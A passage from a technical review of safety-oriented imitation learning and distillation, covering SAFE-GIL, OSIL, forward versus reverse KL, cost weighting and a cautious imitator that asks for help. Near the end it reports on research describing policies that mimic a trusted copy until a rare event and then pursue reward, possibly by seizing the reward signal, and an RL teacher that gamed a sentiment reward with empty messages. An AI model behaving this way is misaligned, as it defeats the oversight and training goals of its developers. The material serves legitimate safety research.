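The training data contain only the expert's own actions, which are now often corrections. Behaviour cloning minimizes its usual symmetric loss on these data.

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the push $d(x)$ by first computing how close the robot would come to a collision from each position $x$ if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance. It then pushes the robot in the direction that shrinks this distance fastest. The maximum size of the push varies randomly from step to step, so that the expert faces both mild and serious danger.

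In tests on a small quadrotor, a person demonstrated the flights. Each policy then flew five times through each of four obstacle arrangements, two of them new. Ordinary behaviour cloning collided in 20%, 60%, 60% and 80% of flights, or 11 of 20 in total, while SAFE-GIL never collided. A policy with a true collision rate of 14% would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 flights without a collision, so the method is clearly better than ordinary cloning but not proven safe.

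Two simulations show the downside of stronger pushes. The largest push is given as a fraction of the strongest steering command, and the last column gives the task cost on runs without a failure.

| Task | Largest push | Failures | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot among obstacles | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
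| | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

For the wheeled robot, the strongest push cut collisions by almost two thirds compared with the weakest, but raised the cost of safe trips by 6%. The aircraft left the runway far less often, but its mean squared distance from the centreline rose by half. Even stronger pushes can be counterproductive, because the expert may be unable to recover.

Random disturbances of the same general kind did not make the wheeled robot safer, so the benefit comes from the direction of the push. The asymmetry enters through this direction, and computing it requires a model of how the robot moves and a definition of failure. The model can be rough. The quadrotor's model ignored the delay between a command and its effect, which was acceptable for choosing pushes but not for a safety filter, which takes over from the policy when a collision is near. Ordinary behaviour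 cloning with such a filter still collided in 40% of flights in one arrangement.

### Inferring costs from trajectories marked as undesirable

Sometimes a developer has neither cost records nor a definition of failure, but can identify recordings of bad behavior, such as running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) infers the costs from such recordings. It starts with a large pool of successful recordings that vary in safety and about 50 that someone has marked as undesirable.

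It first trains a cost model that gives each action in each situation a number between 0 and 1. Adding up the numbers, with less weight on later steps, gives a recording's total cost $C$. Training raises the probability

$$\frac{e^{C(\text{marked})}}{e^{C(\text{marked})}+e^{C(\text{other})}},$$

which pushes the totals of marked recordings above those of recordings from the pool. Some recordings in the pool are unsafe too, but the comparison is right often enough to be useful. A second term in the loss gives neighbouring moments of a recording similar internal representations.

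The policy then minimizes

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning, and $Q$ is the inferred cost-to-go of the policy's own action. The weight $\alpha$ increases automatically when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded actions.

Over six simulated tasks, the resulting policies were nearly 2.8 times better than those of the best competing method. This factor compares the policies' costs in excess of those of a reference policy that had access to the true costs, not their total violations. On the three tasks with a speed limit, the inferred costs worked almost as well as the true ones.

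Results got worse as the number of marked recordings fell from 50 to 5 and as the share of wrongly marked ones rose, though the method still beat its competitors with 20% wrongly marked. It failed when the marked recordings were both unsafe and unsuccessful. There are many ways to be unsuccessful, such as standing still or driving in circles, and a few dozen examples cannot cover them all or show which feature was dangerous.

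The marks also don't indicate severity. If a scraped wing mirror and a fatal crash are both marked, nothing in the training requires a larger penalty for the crash. OSIL can locate the dangerous actions, but the developer has to set the relative penalties for different dangers and the base value of $\alpha$.

### Shifting every action toward caution

All these methods take more work than training an ordinary copy and shifting its output by a safety margin. For example, the car could brake a little harder than the expert or steer a little further from the edge.

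This works only when erring in one direction is always safer. A longer predicted stopping distance, for example, is safer with respect to the lorry ahead. Neither harder nor gentler braking is always safer, because there may be traffic behind as well as ahead. Steering further right protects the car when the cliff is on the left, but endangers it once the road crosses the valley and the cliff is on the right. When an obstacle has a safe path on either side, shifting away from one path may point the car at the obstacle. Policies that try to cover both paths at once face the same danger.

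Even when a shift is in the right direction, its effects accumulate because the policy applies it at every step. Suppose a car copies an expert who drives at a steady 72 km/h, and a cautious shift takes 0.1 metres per second off its speed every second. After ten seconds the car is barely slower. After a minute it is doing 50 km/h and is 180 metres behind where the expert would be. If the expert never drove that slowly on this road, the policy has no example of what to do next.

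A policy that has learned to correct itself limits the damage. If it recovers a tenth of any shortfall in speed each second, the car settles at 1 metre per second below the expert's speed. More generally, if each disturbance shrinks to a fraction $\rho$ of its size at every step, a constant shift of $b$ never displaces the system by more than $b/(1-\rho)$. A small shift then does little harm, but recordings of steady driving may not teach the policy to make this correction.

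Small mistakes build up in the same way without any deliberate shift. Suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 decisions and never recovers, because each error takes it somewhere unfamiliar. On average, it would spend about 5 decisions off course on a trip of 100 and about 19 on a trip of 200, so doubling the trip almost quadruples the harm. This compounding error is why DAgger collects corrections in the situations the learner itself reaches.

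For discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, earlier theory shows that errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, and training on log loss can remove this growth in some cases. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow much faster when the actions are continuous, such as steering angles and forces. The earlier results rely on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time, which it can often do with words but almost never with angles.

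In some constructed tasks, a learner can imitate the expert accurately on the recorded situations, yet its error in use grows at least in proportion to $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. After 100 steps, that factor is about 130. This result applies to smooth policies that react only to the current situation, and it holds even though the system settles down when left alone. If the system is unstable, the factor can be $2^H$ for any kind of policy.

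A one-dimensional example from the same work conveys the idea. Let $x$ be the distance from the expert's path, and suppose it changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=\pm 1.05\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction and the learner doesn't know which sign is true. The expert always stays at zero, so its recordings look the same in both cases. A correction of $-1.05x$ is perfect if the sign is plus, but if it is minus, the distance more than doubles at every step. No correction proportional to $x$ keeps the growth below 5% per step in both cases. A developer who can't tell which correction restores the path can't tell which shift is cautious either.

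These are worst cases, and many real tasks will be easier. But the lower bounds apply to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including methods given the true cost of every action. Cost weights cannot provide the missing information about how the system responds away from the expert's path. Lower error on held-out recordings does not guarantee lower cost in use. In a simulation of the first construction, that error fell during training while the cost in use rose.

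Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's situations are spread widely enough and the expert's corrections stabilize the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers an easy way to get that spread by adding random noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions while recording. It also supports action chunking, where the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before it looks again, and concludes that near-optimal imitation doesn't require asking the expert for more advice.

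This result is compatible with SAFE-GIL, where random noise didn't reduce collisions, because the two concern different goals. Noise in all directions teaches a learner to stay near the expert's path. Avoiding a collision after a large error requires examples from close to the obstacle, which random noise rarely produces in a small set of demonstrations. A developer who wants to make a policy more cautious should therefore first record how the expert recovers from errors in the direction the change will push the policy. For the car that drives too slowly, the developer would record the expert getting back up to speed in traffic.

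## Choosing the direction of the divergence

Many policies output a probability for each possible action instead of a single steering angle. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Distillation usually compares these probabilities with the teacher's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions that penalize the same error by different amounts. Both directions weight errors by how probable an action is, not by how much harm it does, so choosing between them does not by itself make a policy more cautious about harmful actions.

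### What each direction penalizes

Let $T(a)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to action $a$, and $S(a)$ the student's. Forward KL averages over the teacher's actions, and reverse KL averages over the student's:

$$\text{forward}=\sum_a T(a)\log\frac{T(a)}{S(a)},\qquad \text{reverse}=\sum_a S(a)\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)}.$$

Forward KL mainly penalizes the student for leaving out what the teacher does, and is infinite if the student never takes an action that the teacher sometimes takes. Reverse KL mainly penalizes the student for adding what the teacher does not do, and is infinite if the student sometimes takes an action that the teacher never takes. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the teacher's distribution. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) describes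 both as common objectives in imitation learning. Behaviour cloning with cross-entropy minimizes forward KL, because cross-entropy and forward KL differ only by a quantity that the student can't change.

Suppose the teacher takes a dangerous action with probability 0.0001 and the student takes it with probability 0.01. The table gives both divergences and the total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) for this case and for the case with the two probabilities swapped.

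| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 0.0001, student 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 0.0099 |
| Teacher 0.01, student 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 |

Reverse KL penalizes the added danger almost four times as much as forward KL does, which resembles a cost ratio of 4 to 1. But the factor changes with the size of the error. It is 1.3 when the student's probability is 0.0002 and 5.7 when the probability is 0.5.

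When the student is close to the teacher, the two directions give the same training gradients to a first approximation, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. Both directions also have the same minimum, an exact copy of the teacher, if the student can represent any distribution (*Distilling Policy Distillation*, 2019). The choice of direction, like the choice of cost weights, matters when the copy is inexact.

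### Passing a tree on the left or the right

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) studies experts who do the same task in different ways. In its main example, the expert avoids a tree by passing it on the left or the right equally often, but the learner can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width.

Forward KL puts the centre of the curve at the average of the demonstrations, so the learner drives into the tree. A curve over the left-hand path would give almost no probability to the right-hand one, and forward KL penalizes this heavily. Forward KL has no term that directly penalizes the learner for going where the expert never goes. Allowing a wider curve doesn't solve the problem. If the expert passes about 2 metres to either side of the tree's centre, the best fit under forward KL still puts almost 40% of passes within a metre of the centre.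 Reverse KL puts the curve over one of the two paths, either of which is safe.

Ke and colleagues also tested a problem with three actions. The expert takes $a$ and $b$ equally often and never takes $c$. The learner must always take $a$, always take $b$, or use a fixed mixture of all three. Suppose the mixture takes $c$ 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The mixture still has the lowest forward KL, at 2.3, because a policy that always takes $a$ never takes $b$ and so has infinite divergence. Under reverse KL, the mixture has infinite divergence, while always taking $a$ gives 0.69.

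The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of teacher and student from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and always finite. In this problem, the mixture has the lower divergence once $c$ makes up less than half of it. Ke and colleagues likewise found that the solution that minimized Jensen–Shannon lay between those for the two KL directions and depended on the mixture. In a small grid with an undesirable centre square, the best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon gave policies that interpolated between them.

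Their larger experiments provide less evidence about the tree problem because the demonstrations showed only one way of doing each task. On six simulated robots, reverse KL earned more reward than Jensen–Shannon on three and about the same on the other three, but both methods needed some of the true reward mixed into training to work reliably.

Minimizing reverse KL also doesn't select for safety. If the left-hand path runs along a cliff and the expert takes it 60% of the time, the best single curve under reverse KL covers that path because it is more common.

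### Training on the student's own outputs

A language model can assign 50% probability to "left" and 50% to "right", so it doesn't have to average them. It can still fail to match a larger teacher in other ways, and the direction of the divergence affects which ones.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. As in DAgger, this lets the student learn from its own mistakes, with the teacher as the expert. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is an early account of the method. *E2-OPSD* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now a standard part of training in the Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 models, and that reverse KL is a common choice of divergence.

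Reverse KL is convenient here because it averages over the student's own tokens. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that developers can estimate it from the one token the student chose, using $\log T(a)-\log S(a)$ as a reward. In the example where the teacher gives the dangerous action a probability of 0.0001 and the student gives it 0.01, the student receives a reward of −4.6 whenever it takes that action, about once in 100 tries.

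Now suppose the rare action is a useful warning that the teacher gives with probability 0.01 and the student with probability 0.0001. The reward for giving it is +4.6, but the student produces it only once in 10,000 cases. This form of training therefore corrects an added action much sooner than a missing one, regardless of which is more harmful.

On-policy training can use either forward or reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman point out that a developer can choose the source of the text and the divergence separately, as long as the divergence compares the models one token at a time. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with all four combinations of forward or reverse KL and student-written or teacher-written answers. Changing the direction of the KL affected the spread of the student's probabilities two to three times as much as changing who wrote the answers.

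### Effects on entropy and diversity

Suppose a driver overtakes 50% of the time on a straight road and 0.1% of the time before a blind bend. The two situations are equally common, and the student imitating the driver can't tell them apart. Forward KL makes the student overtake 25% of the time in both, the average of the driver's probabilities. Reverse KL averages the log-odds instead, which gives 3%. The two students also differ in entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread across the options. Using natural logarithms, entropy is zero if one option is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. The driver's average entropy is 0.35, while the student's is 0.56 under forward KL and 0.14 under reverse KL.

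Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward KL raises the student's average entropy above the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains after training, which is 0.21 in this example. The proof covers any model with the usual output layer of a language model, provided that training has converged. They confirmed a version of this result on the OLMo 2 language models. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but in their simplified model it raised entropy when the teacher was too hard to copy. They did not see that increase in full-sized language models.

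Jin and colleagues measured the loss of diversity on competition mathematics. In the teacher's answers, 18.5% of tokens came from points of high uncertainty (entropy of at least 1), compared with 6.8% for the student after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. At such points, a solution could often continue in several valid ways.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On four mathematics tests, the average scores of students trained with forward and reverse KL differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and reverse KL was ahead on three. Adding forward KL to reverse KL only where the teacher was uncertain did better than either alone. Compared with reverse KL alone, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 percentage points for the smallest student and 5.1 for the largest.

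Too much entropy can also be harmful. Liu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution. Under forward KL, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. They instead chose the direction for each token, using forward KL where the student was more certain than the teacher and reverse KL where it was less certain. For one student, this raised the average mathematics score from 44.6 to 47.6.

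Researchers disagree about which direction makes training more stable. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), on-policy training collapsed with forward KL but remained stable with reverse KL. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Under reverse KL, the student's entropy rose sharply and then fell almost to zero, as the student found a narrow way of answering that kept the divergence low without learning the teacher's reasoning. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) uses reverse KL for mathematics and Jensen–Shannon divergence for other tasks, for stability. A developer should probably test both directions on the task at hand.

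Forward KL can also be low when the student writes nonsense. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes this in a small Llama model during the early steps of on-policy training. The divergence became small while the entropy of both models approached 12, equivalent to choosing at random among about 163,000 tokens. The student's text had become so unpredictable that the teacher's next-token distribution was also nearly uniform, and therefore close to the student's.

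### Why the direction is not a cost ratio

Which divergence is safer depends on the action being imitated. In the overtaking example, reverse KL is safer because it makes the student overtake before a blind bend 3% of the time instead of 25%. The same calculation favours forward KL when the action is braking. If the driver brakes 50% of the time for a pedestrian near the kerb and 0.1% of the time for a post, and the student can't tell them apart, the student brakes for 25% of pedestrians under forward KL but only 3% under reverse KL.

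Neither formula contains information about which actions are harmful. Reverse KL penalizes a rare good action as much as an equally rare bad one. If the teacher sounds the horn or swerves into oncoming traffic, each with the same tiny probability, a student that does either too often receives the same penalty. This indifference to harm can be useful against dangers that nobody has listed, because a limit on the student's reverse KL from a trusted policy restricts every action that the policy almost never takes.

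Training details can also give some errors more influence for reasons unrelated to harm. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, found that with a common way of estimating reverse KL from sampled tokens, tokens to which the student gave a low probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the updates. An unusual synonym could therefore affect training more than a dangerous instruction to which the student already gives a high probability.

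### Adding the missing costs

One remedy is to multiply the whole divergence in a given situation by a weight. In the driving examples, suppose errors before a blind bend, or near a pedestrian, count nine times as much as errors in the other situation. The best student then acts as follows:

| Action and weights | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, equal weights | 25% | 3% |
| Overtaking, blind bend weighted 9 to 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
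| Braking, equal weights | 25% | 3% |
| Braking, pedestrian weighted 9 to 1 | 45% | 33% |

The weights make the student overtake less and brake more under either direction of the divergence, but they can't make it safer than the teacher. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out that multiplying a divergence by a positive number doesn't change which distribution minimizes it. The target in each situation is therefore still the teacher's distribution, and the weights determine which situations a student with limited capacity copies well.

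*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in more languages. Each token's weight is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is high if the teacher is confident, and the second is high if the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability. If the teacher is certain, a preferred token that the student gives a 10% probability gets 18 times the weight of one it gives 95%. On average, safety-critical tokens received higher weights than others. But the formula doesn't measure harm, so a confident disagreement over a comma could get as much weight as one over a refusal.

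Changing the target requires a different weight for each action inside the sum, and these weights are easy to set backwards. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) shows that if each action's term in forward KL has a weight $w(a)$, the student's target becomes proportional to $w(a)\,T(a)$. If a developer gives a dangerous action a weight of 100 because it is 100 times as harmful, its target probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0099, and the student learns to take it almost 100 times as often. To make the action rarer, its weight must be less than 1. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses all-or-nothing weights with reverse KL, keeping only the terms for a small set of safety-related tokens so that training on refusals doesn't disturb the rest of the vocabulary.

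It is less confusing to leave the divergence alone and add the expected cost of the student's actions. Ke and colleagues suggest something similar for known constraints, such as not hitting obstacles. If action $a$ has cost $c(a)$, the objective is

$$\text{divergence}+\lambda\sum_a S(a)\,c(a),$$

where $\lambda$ converts units of harm into units of divergence, like the Lagrange multiplier in the previous section. Setting the slope to zero gives the best student for each direction:

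$$\text{reverse: } S(a)\propto T(a)\,e^{-\lambda c(a)},\qquad \text{forward: } S(a)=\frac{T(a)}{\mu+\lambda c(a)},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only the dangerous action has a cost, the results are:

| Objective | Best probability of the dangerous action |
|---|---|
| Either direction, no costs | 0.0001 |
| Either direction, whole situation weighted by 100 | 0.0001 |
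| Forward KL, dangerous action's term weighted by 100 | 0.0099 |
| Forward KL, dangerous action's term weighted by 1/100 | 0.000001 |
| Reverse KL plus a penalty $\lambda c$ of 4.6 | 0.000001 |
| Forward KL plus a penalty $\lambda c$ of 99 | 0.000001 |

The direction of the divergence affects how strongly a given penalty suppresses an action. With reverse KL, a penalty of 4.6 makes the penalized action 100 times rarer than in the teacher, and doubling the penalty to 9.2 makes it 10,000 times rarer. With forward KL, it takes a penalty of 99 to make the action 100 times rarer, and doubling that to 198 makes it only about 200 times rarer. A developer who switches direction therefore has to set $\lambda$ again, because a penalty that was moderate before the switch can be much too strong or too weak after it.

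In language models, harm usually comes from a whole answer rather than one token. "Sure" is harmless by itself, but it may begin an answer that explains how to make a poison. With reverse KL over whole answers, the best student multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the average of $e^{-\lambda C}$ over the teacher's possible continuations, where $C$ is the cost of the complete answer. Suppose 90% of the teacher's continuations after "Sure" are harmful, with a penalty of $\lambda C=4.6$, and none are harmful after "I can't". The factor is $0.9\times 0.01+0.1=0.109$ for "Sure" and 1 for "I can't", so the odds of "Sure" against "I can't" fall by a factor of about nine. Estimating these factors requires information about likely continuations, as does estimating the cost-to-go in AggreVaTe.

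Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, estimate the consequences of copying each token in another way. They start from the observation that ordinary on-policy distillation gives every teacher signal equal weight, although moving closer to the teacher doesn't guarantee a better result. In each round, their method:

1. takes a temporary training step with equal weights;
2. lets the resulting student write new answers and checks whether they are correct;
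3. calculates how a small change in each token's weight would have affected the reward;
4. undoes the temporary step and trains with the adjusted weights.

A weight can become negative, which pushes the student away from the teacher's preference. With the same number of generated answers, the method beat the strongest alternative by 6.5 percentage points on mathematics with a small student and 2.5 points with a larger one.

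These experiments rewarded correct answers and did not measure harm. The same procedure could penalize harmful answers, with a larger penalty for the worse kind of error. It would need a reliable way to recognize harm in the student's answers, and enough harmful answers to show which tokens lead to harm. If the student writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 512 answers, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, would have only about a 5% chance of containing one.

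## Underestimating every action and asking for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that needs neither examples of harm nor a cost ratio. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. An unnecessary question is a less serious error than an action the demonstrator would not have taken.

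### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight that reflects how likely it is to be correct. At every step, it does the following:

1. If the demonstrator has just acted, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It keeps only the plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.05$ and weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, only the model with 1% drops out.
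3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it.
4. It takes each action with that probability, and asks the demonstrator to choose with whatever probability remains.

Suppose three models are plausible and there are two possible actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
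| Imitator (lowest value) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The imitator takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator for help with probability 0.2. If Model 1 is correct, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.6 when asked. The overall probability of A is then $0.5+0.2\times 0.6=0.62$, close to the demonstrator's 0.6.

The example can also include a dangerous action C that the demonstrator never takes. Model 1 assigns C zero probability, while Models 2 and 3 each assign it 1%. An ordinary Bayesian copy averages the models, so with equal weights it would take C about once in 150 decisions. The imitator never takes C, because an action is ruled out if even one plausible model assigns it zero probability.

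The imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets. According to Cohen and colleagues, earlier formal work on imitation assumed repeated episodes, with a fresh start each time. Many tasks don't allow this. For example, a sales representative who offends a client by email can't restart the relationship.

### The guarantees and a toy test

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the correct model, $|A|$ the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. If the correct model is on the list, then

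$$P(\text{it always stays plausible})\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w},\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Bigr]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr).$$

Because the sum of cubed asking probabilities is finite, questions must become rare, but they need not stop. For example, an asking probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ has a finite sum of cubes and produces about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

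As long as the correct model stays plausible, the imitator's own probability of choosing an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Asking for help adds $\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's probability, so the action's total probability is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's. An action the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability zero unless the correct model drops out, which happens with probability at most $\alpha/w$.

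The guarantee is weaker for events that are unlikely but possible, because the factors $1+\theta_t$ multiply from step to step. Suppose an event within the first $t$ steps has probability $p$ when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $q$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model stays plausible. The proof gives

$$q\,\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t^2 s}{q}\right)^{1/3}\right)\le p.$$

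For a fixed $t$, as $p$ shrinks toward zero, $q$ must shrink too. An online post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, stresses that this limit is over ever rarer events, not over time. The bound also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

This guarantee doesn't require a limit on how bad an event can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the chance of devastating events well below 1%, so raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should cause much more concern than raising it from 1% to 2%. The absolute error in probability would be about one percentage point in both cases.

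The imitator was tested on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 possible agents. A client quits when the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes, and a single missing feature is enough if the client always demands it.

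Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients made requests on only three steps in eight, so it asked for help with about 4% of requests. It was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. For one combination of features, the plausible models gave probabilities from 11% to 44%. The most probable model gave 22%, but the imitator used the lowest probability, 11%.

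The test was favourable because its setup guaranteed that the true agent was on the list. It also didn't include an ordinary imitator, so it doesn't show how many clients one would have lost.

The imitator did far better in the test than its bounds guarantee. With the test's $\alpha=10^{-14}$ and equal prior weights, the limit $s$ on the sum of cubes is about $2\times 10^{50}$, while the actual sum over a run can't have been much more than 487. The bound on rare events is just as loose. With two actions, a prior weight of 1% on the correct model and $\alpha=0.0001$, it is uninformative for a 1,000-step task unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below $10^{-7{,}000{,}000}$. At such settings, only the guarantee about actions the demonstrator never takes is useful in practice.

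Part of the looseness comes from $\alpha$, which has to be well below the prior weight $w$. If $\alpha/w$ stays fixed, $s$ grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so halving $w$ makes $s$ about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator make every decision at first, which usually raises the correct model's weight before the imitator takes over.

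### Why an ordinary copy gives no such guarantee

Developers of language models often train a copy of human behaviour and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a limit on the KL divergence from the copy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this limit may not keep the new policy close to the people it was meant to resemble. Three divergences matter:

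- Imitation keeps $\text{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{copy})$ small.
- The limit during reinforcement learning keeps $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{copy})$ small.
- Safety requires a small $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$.

Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality: if two towns are both near a third, they are near each other. KL divergence doesn't. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, the copy takes it with probability $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, and the new policy is identical to the copy. Then

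$$\text{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{copy})=-\log(1-\varepsilon/2)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{copy})=0,$$

but $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$ is infinite.

Reinforcement learning can make this much worse if the action earns a high reward. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the copy takes the action 0.5% of the time. A new policy that takes it half the time has a KL divergence from the copy of only 2 nats.

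Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that only the actions with the highest expected reward then become more likely, even if the copy is perfect. If the limit is 1%, the new policy can take a highly rewarded action 1% of the time even if the trusted policy never takes it. A limit on KL divergence from a perfect copy would forbid that action.

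### Novel situations

The gap between copy and original is hardest to close in situations the copy has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized copy based on Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computable models of the trusted policy. Each extra bit in a model's shortest program halves the model's prior weight.

Some events have never happened but are easy to describe, such as reaching step one billion. For every program, there is a longer one that behaves identically until such an event and then pursues reward almost as well as possible. Past data cannot distinguish the two programs because they have made the same predictions. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits, programs that switch keep at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the total weight.

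After the event, a new policy can therefore adopt the reward-seeking behaviour at a cost of at most $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence. For a switch of 20 bits, the share is about one in a million and the cost is at most 14 nats. More generally,

$$\Delta=K(\text{event})+K(\text{reward function})+K(\text{target})+d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something and $d$ is a constant. The target is the reward to aim for, multiplied by the probability that the copy gave to the history so far.

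This formula doesn't depend directly on how safely the trusted people behaved or how much of their behaviour the copy has seen. More data helps only because the simplest events stop being unprecedented once they occur. It helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also imitate the copy until such an event occurs and save its whole KL budget for that moment.

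The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. The theorem also describes an ideal learner that no one can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment used Mixtral, a language model close to the state of the art at the time. One copy of Mixtral played a student. An agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The agent started from Mixtral's predictions and had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

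The agent learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with an empty message, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. Once a few messages were empty, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added little. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and thus more rewards, into the conversation.

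GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. Doubling the length of conversations while keeping the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but empty messages stayed about as common for the 10-nat agent and became more common for the 20-nat agent. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence over a conversation as well as the average per token.

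A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt a behaviour to which Mixtral gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral. They didn't measure this, and web text may contain more broken transcripts with empty messages than they assume.

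The experiments show that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple behaviour that the copy failed to rule out. They don't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. Also, a silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous. The researchers discarded one of the seven training runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

### Using the cautious imitator as the reference

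The 2024 paper proposes measuring the new policy's divergence from the 2022 imitator instead of an ordinary copy. While the correct model stays plausible, the imitator gives each action at most the trusted policy's probability. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

$$\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{trusted})\le\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{imitator}).$$

Limiting the right-hand side then also limits the left. In the example with actions A and B, a policy that always takes A has a divergence of 0.69 from the imitator. If Model 1 is correct, the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is 0.51.

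The drawback is that any policy that always acts diverges from the imitator whenever the plausible models disagree. If the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, the divergence is at least $-\log 0.8=0.22$ nats per decision, so a budget of 10 nats allows only 44 such decisions. The new policy must therefore be able to decline to act and ask for help.

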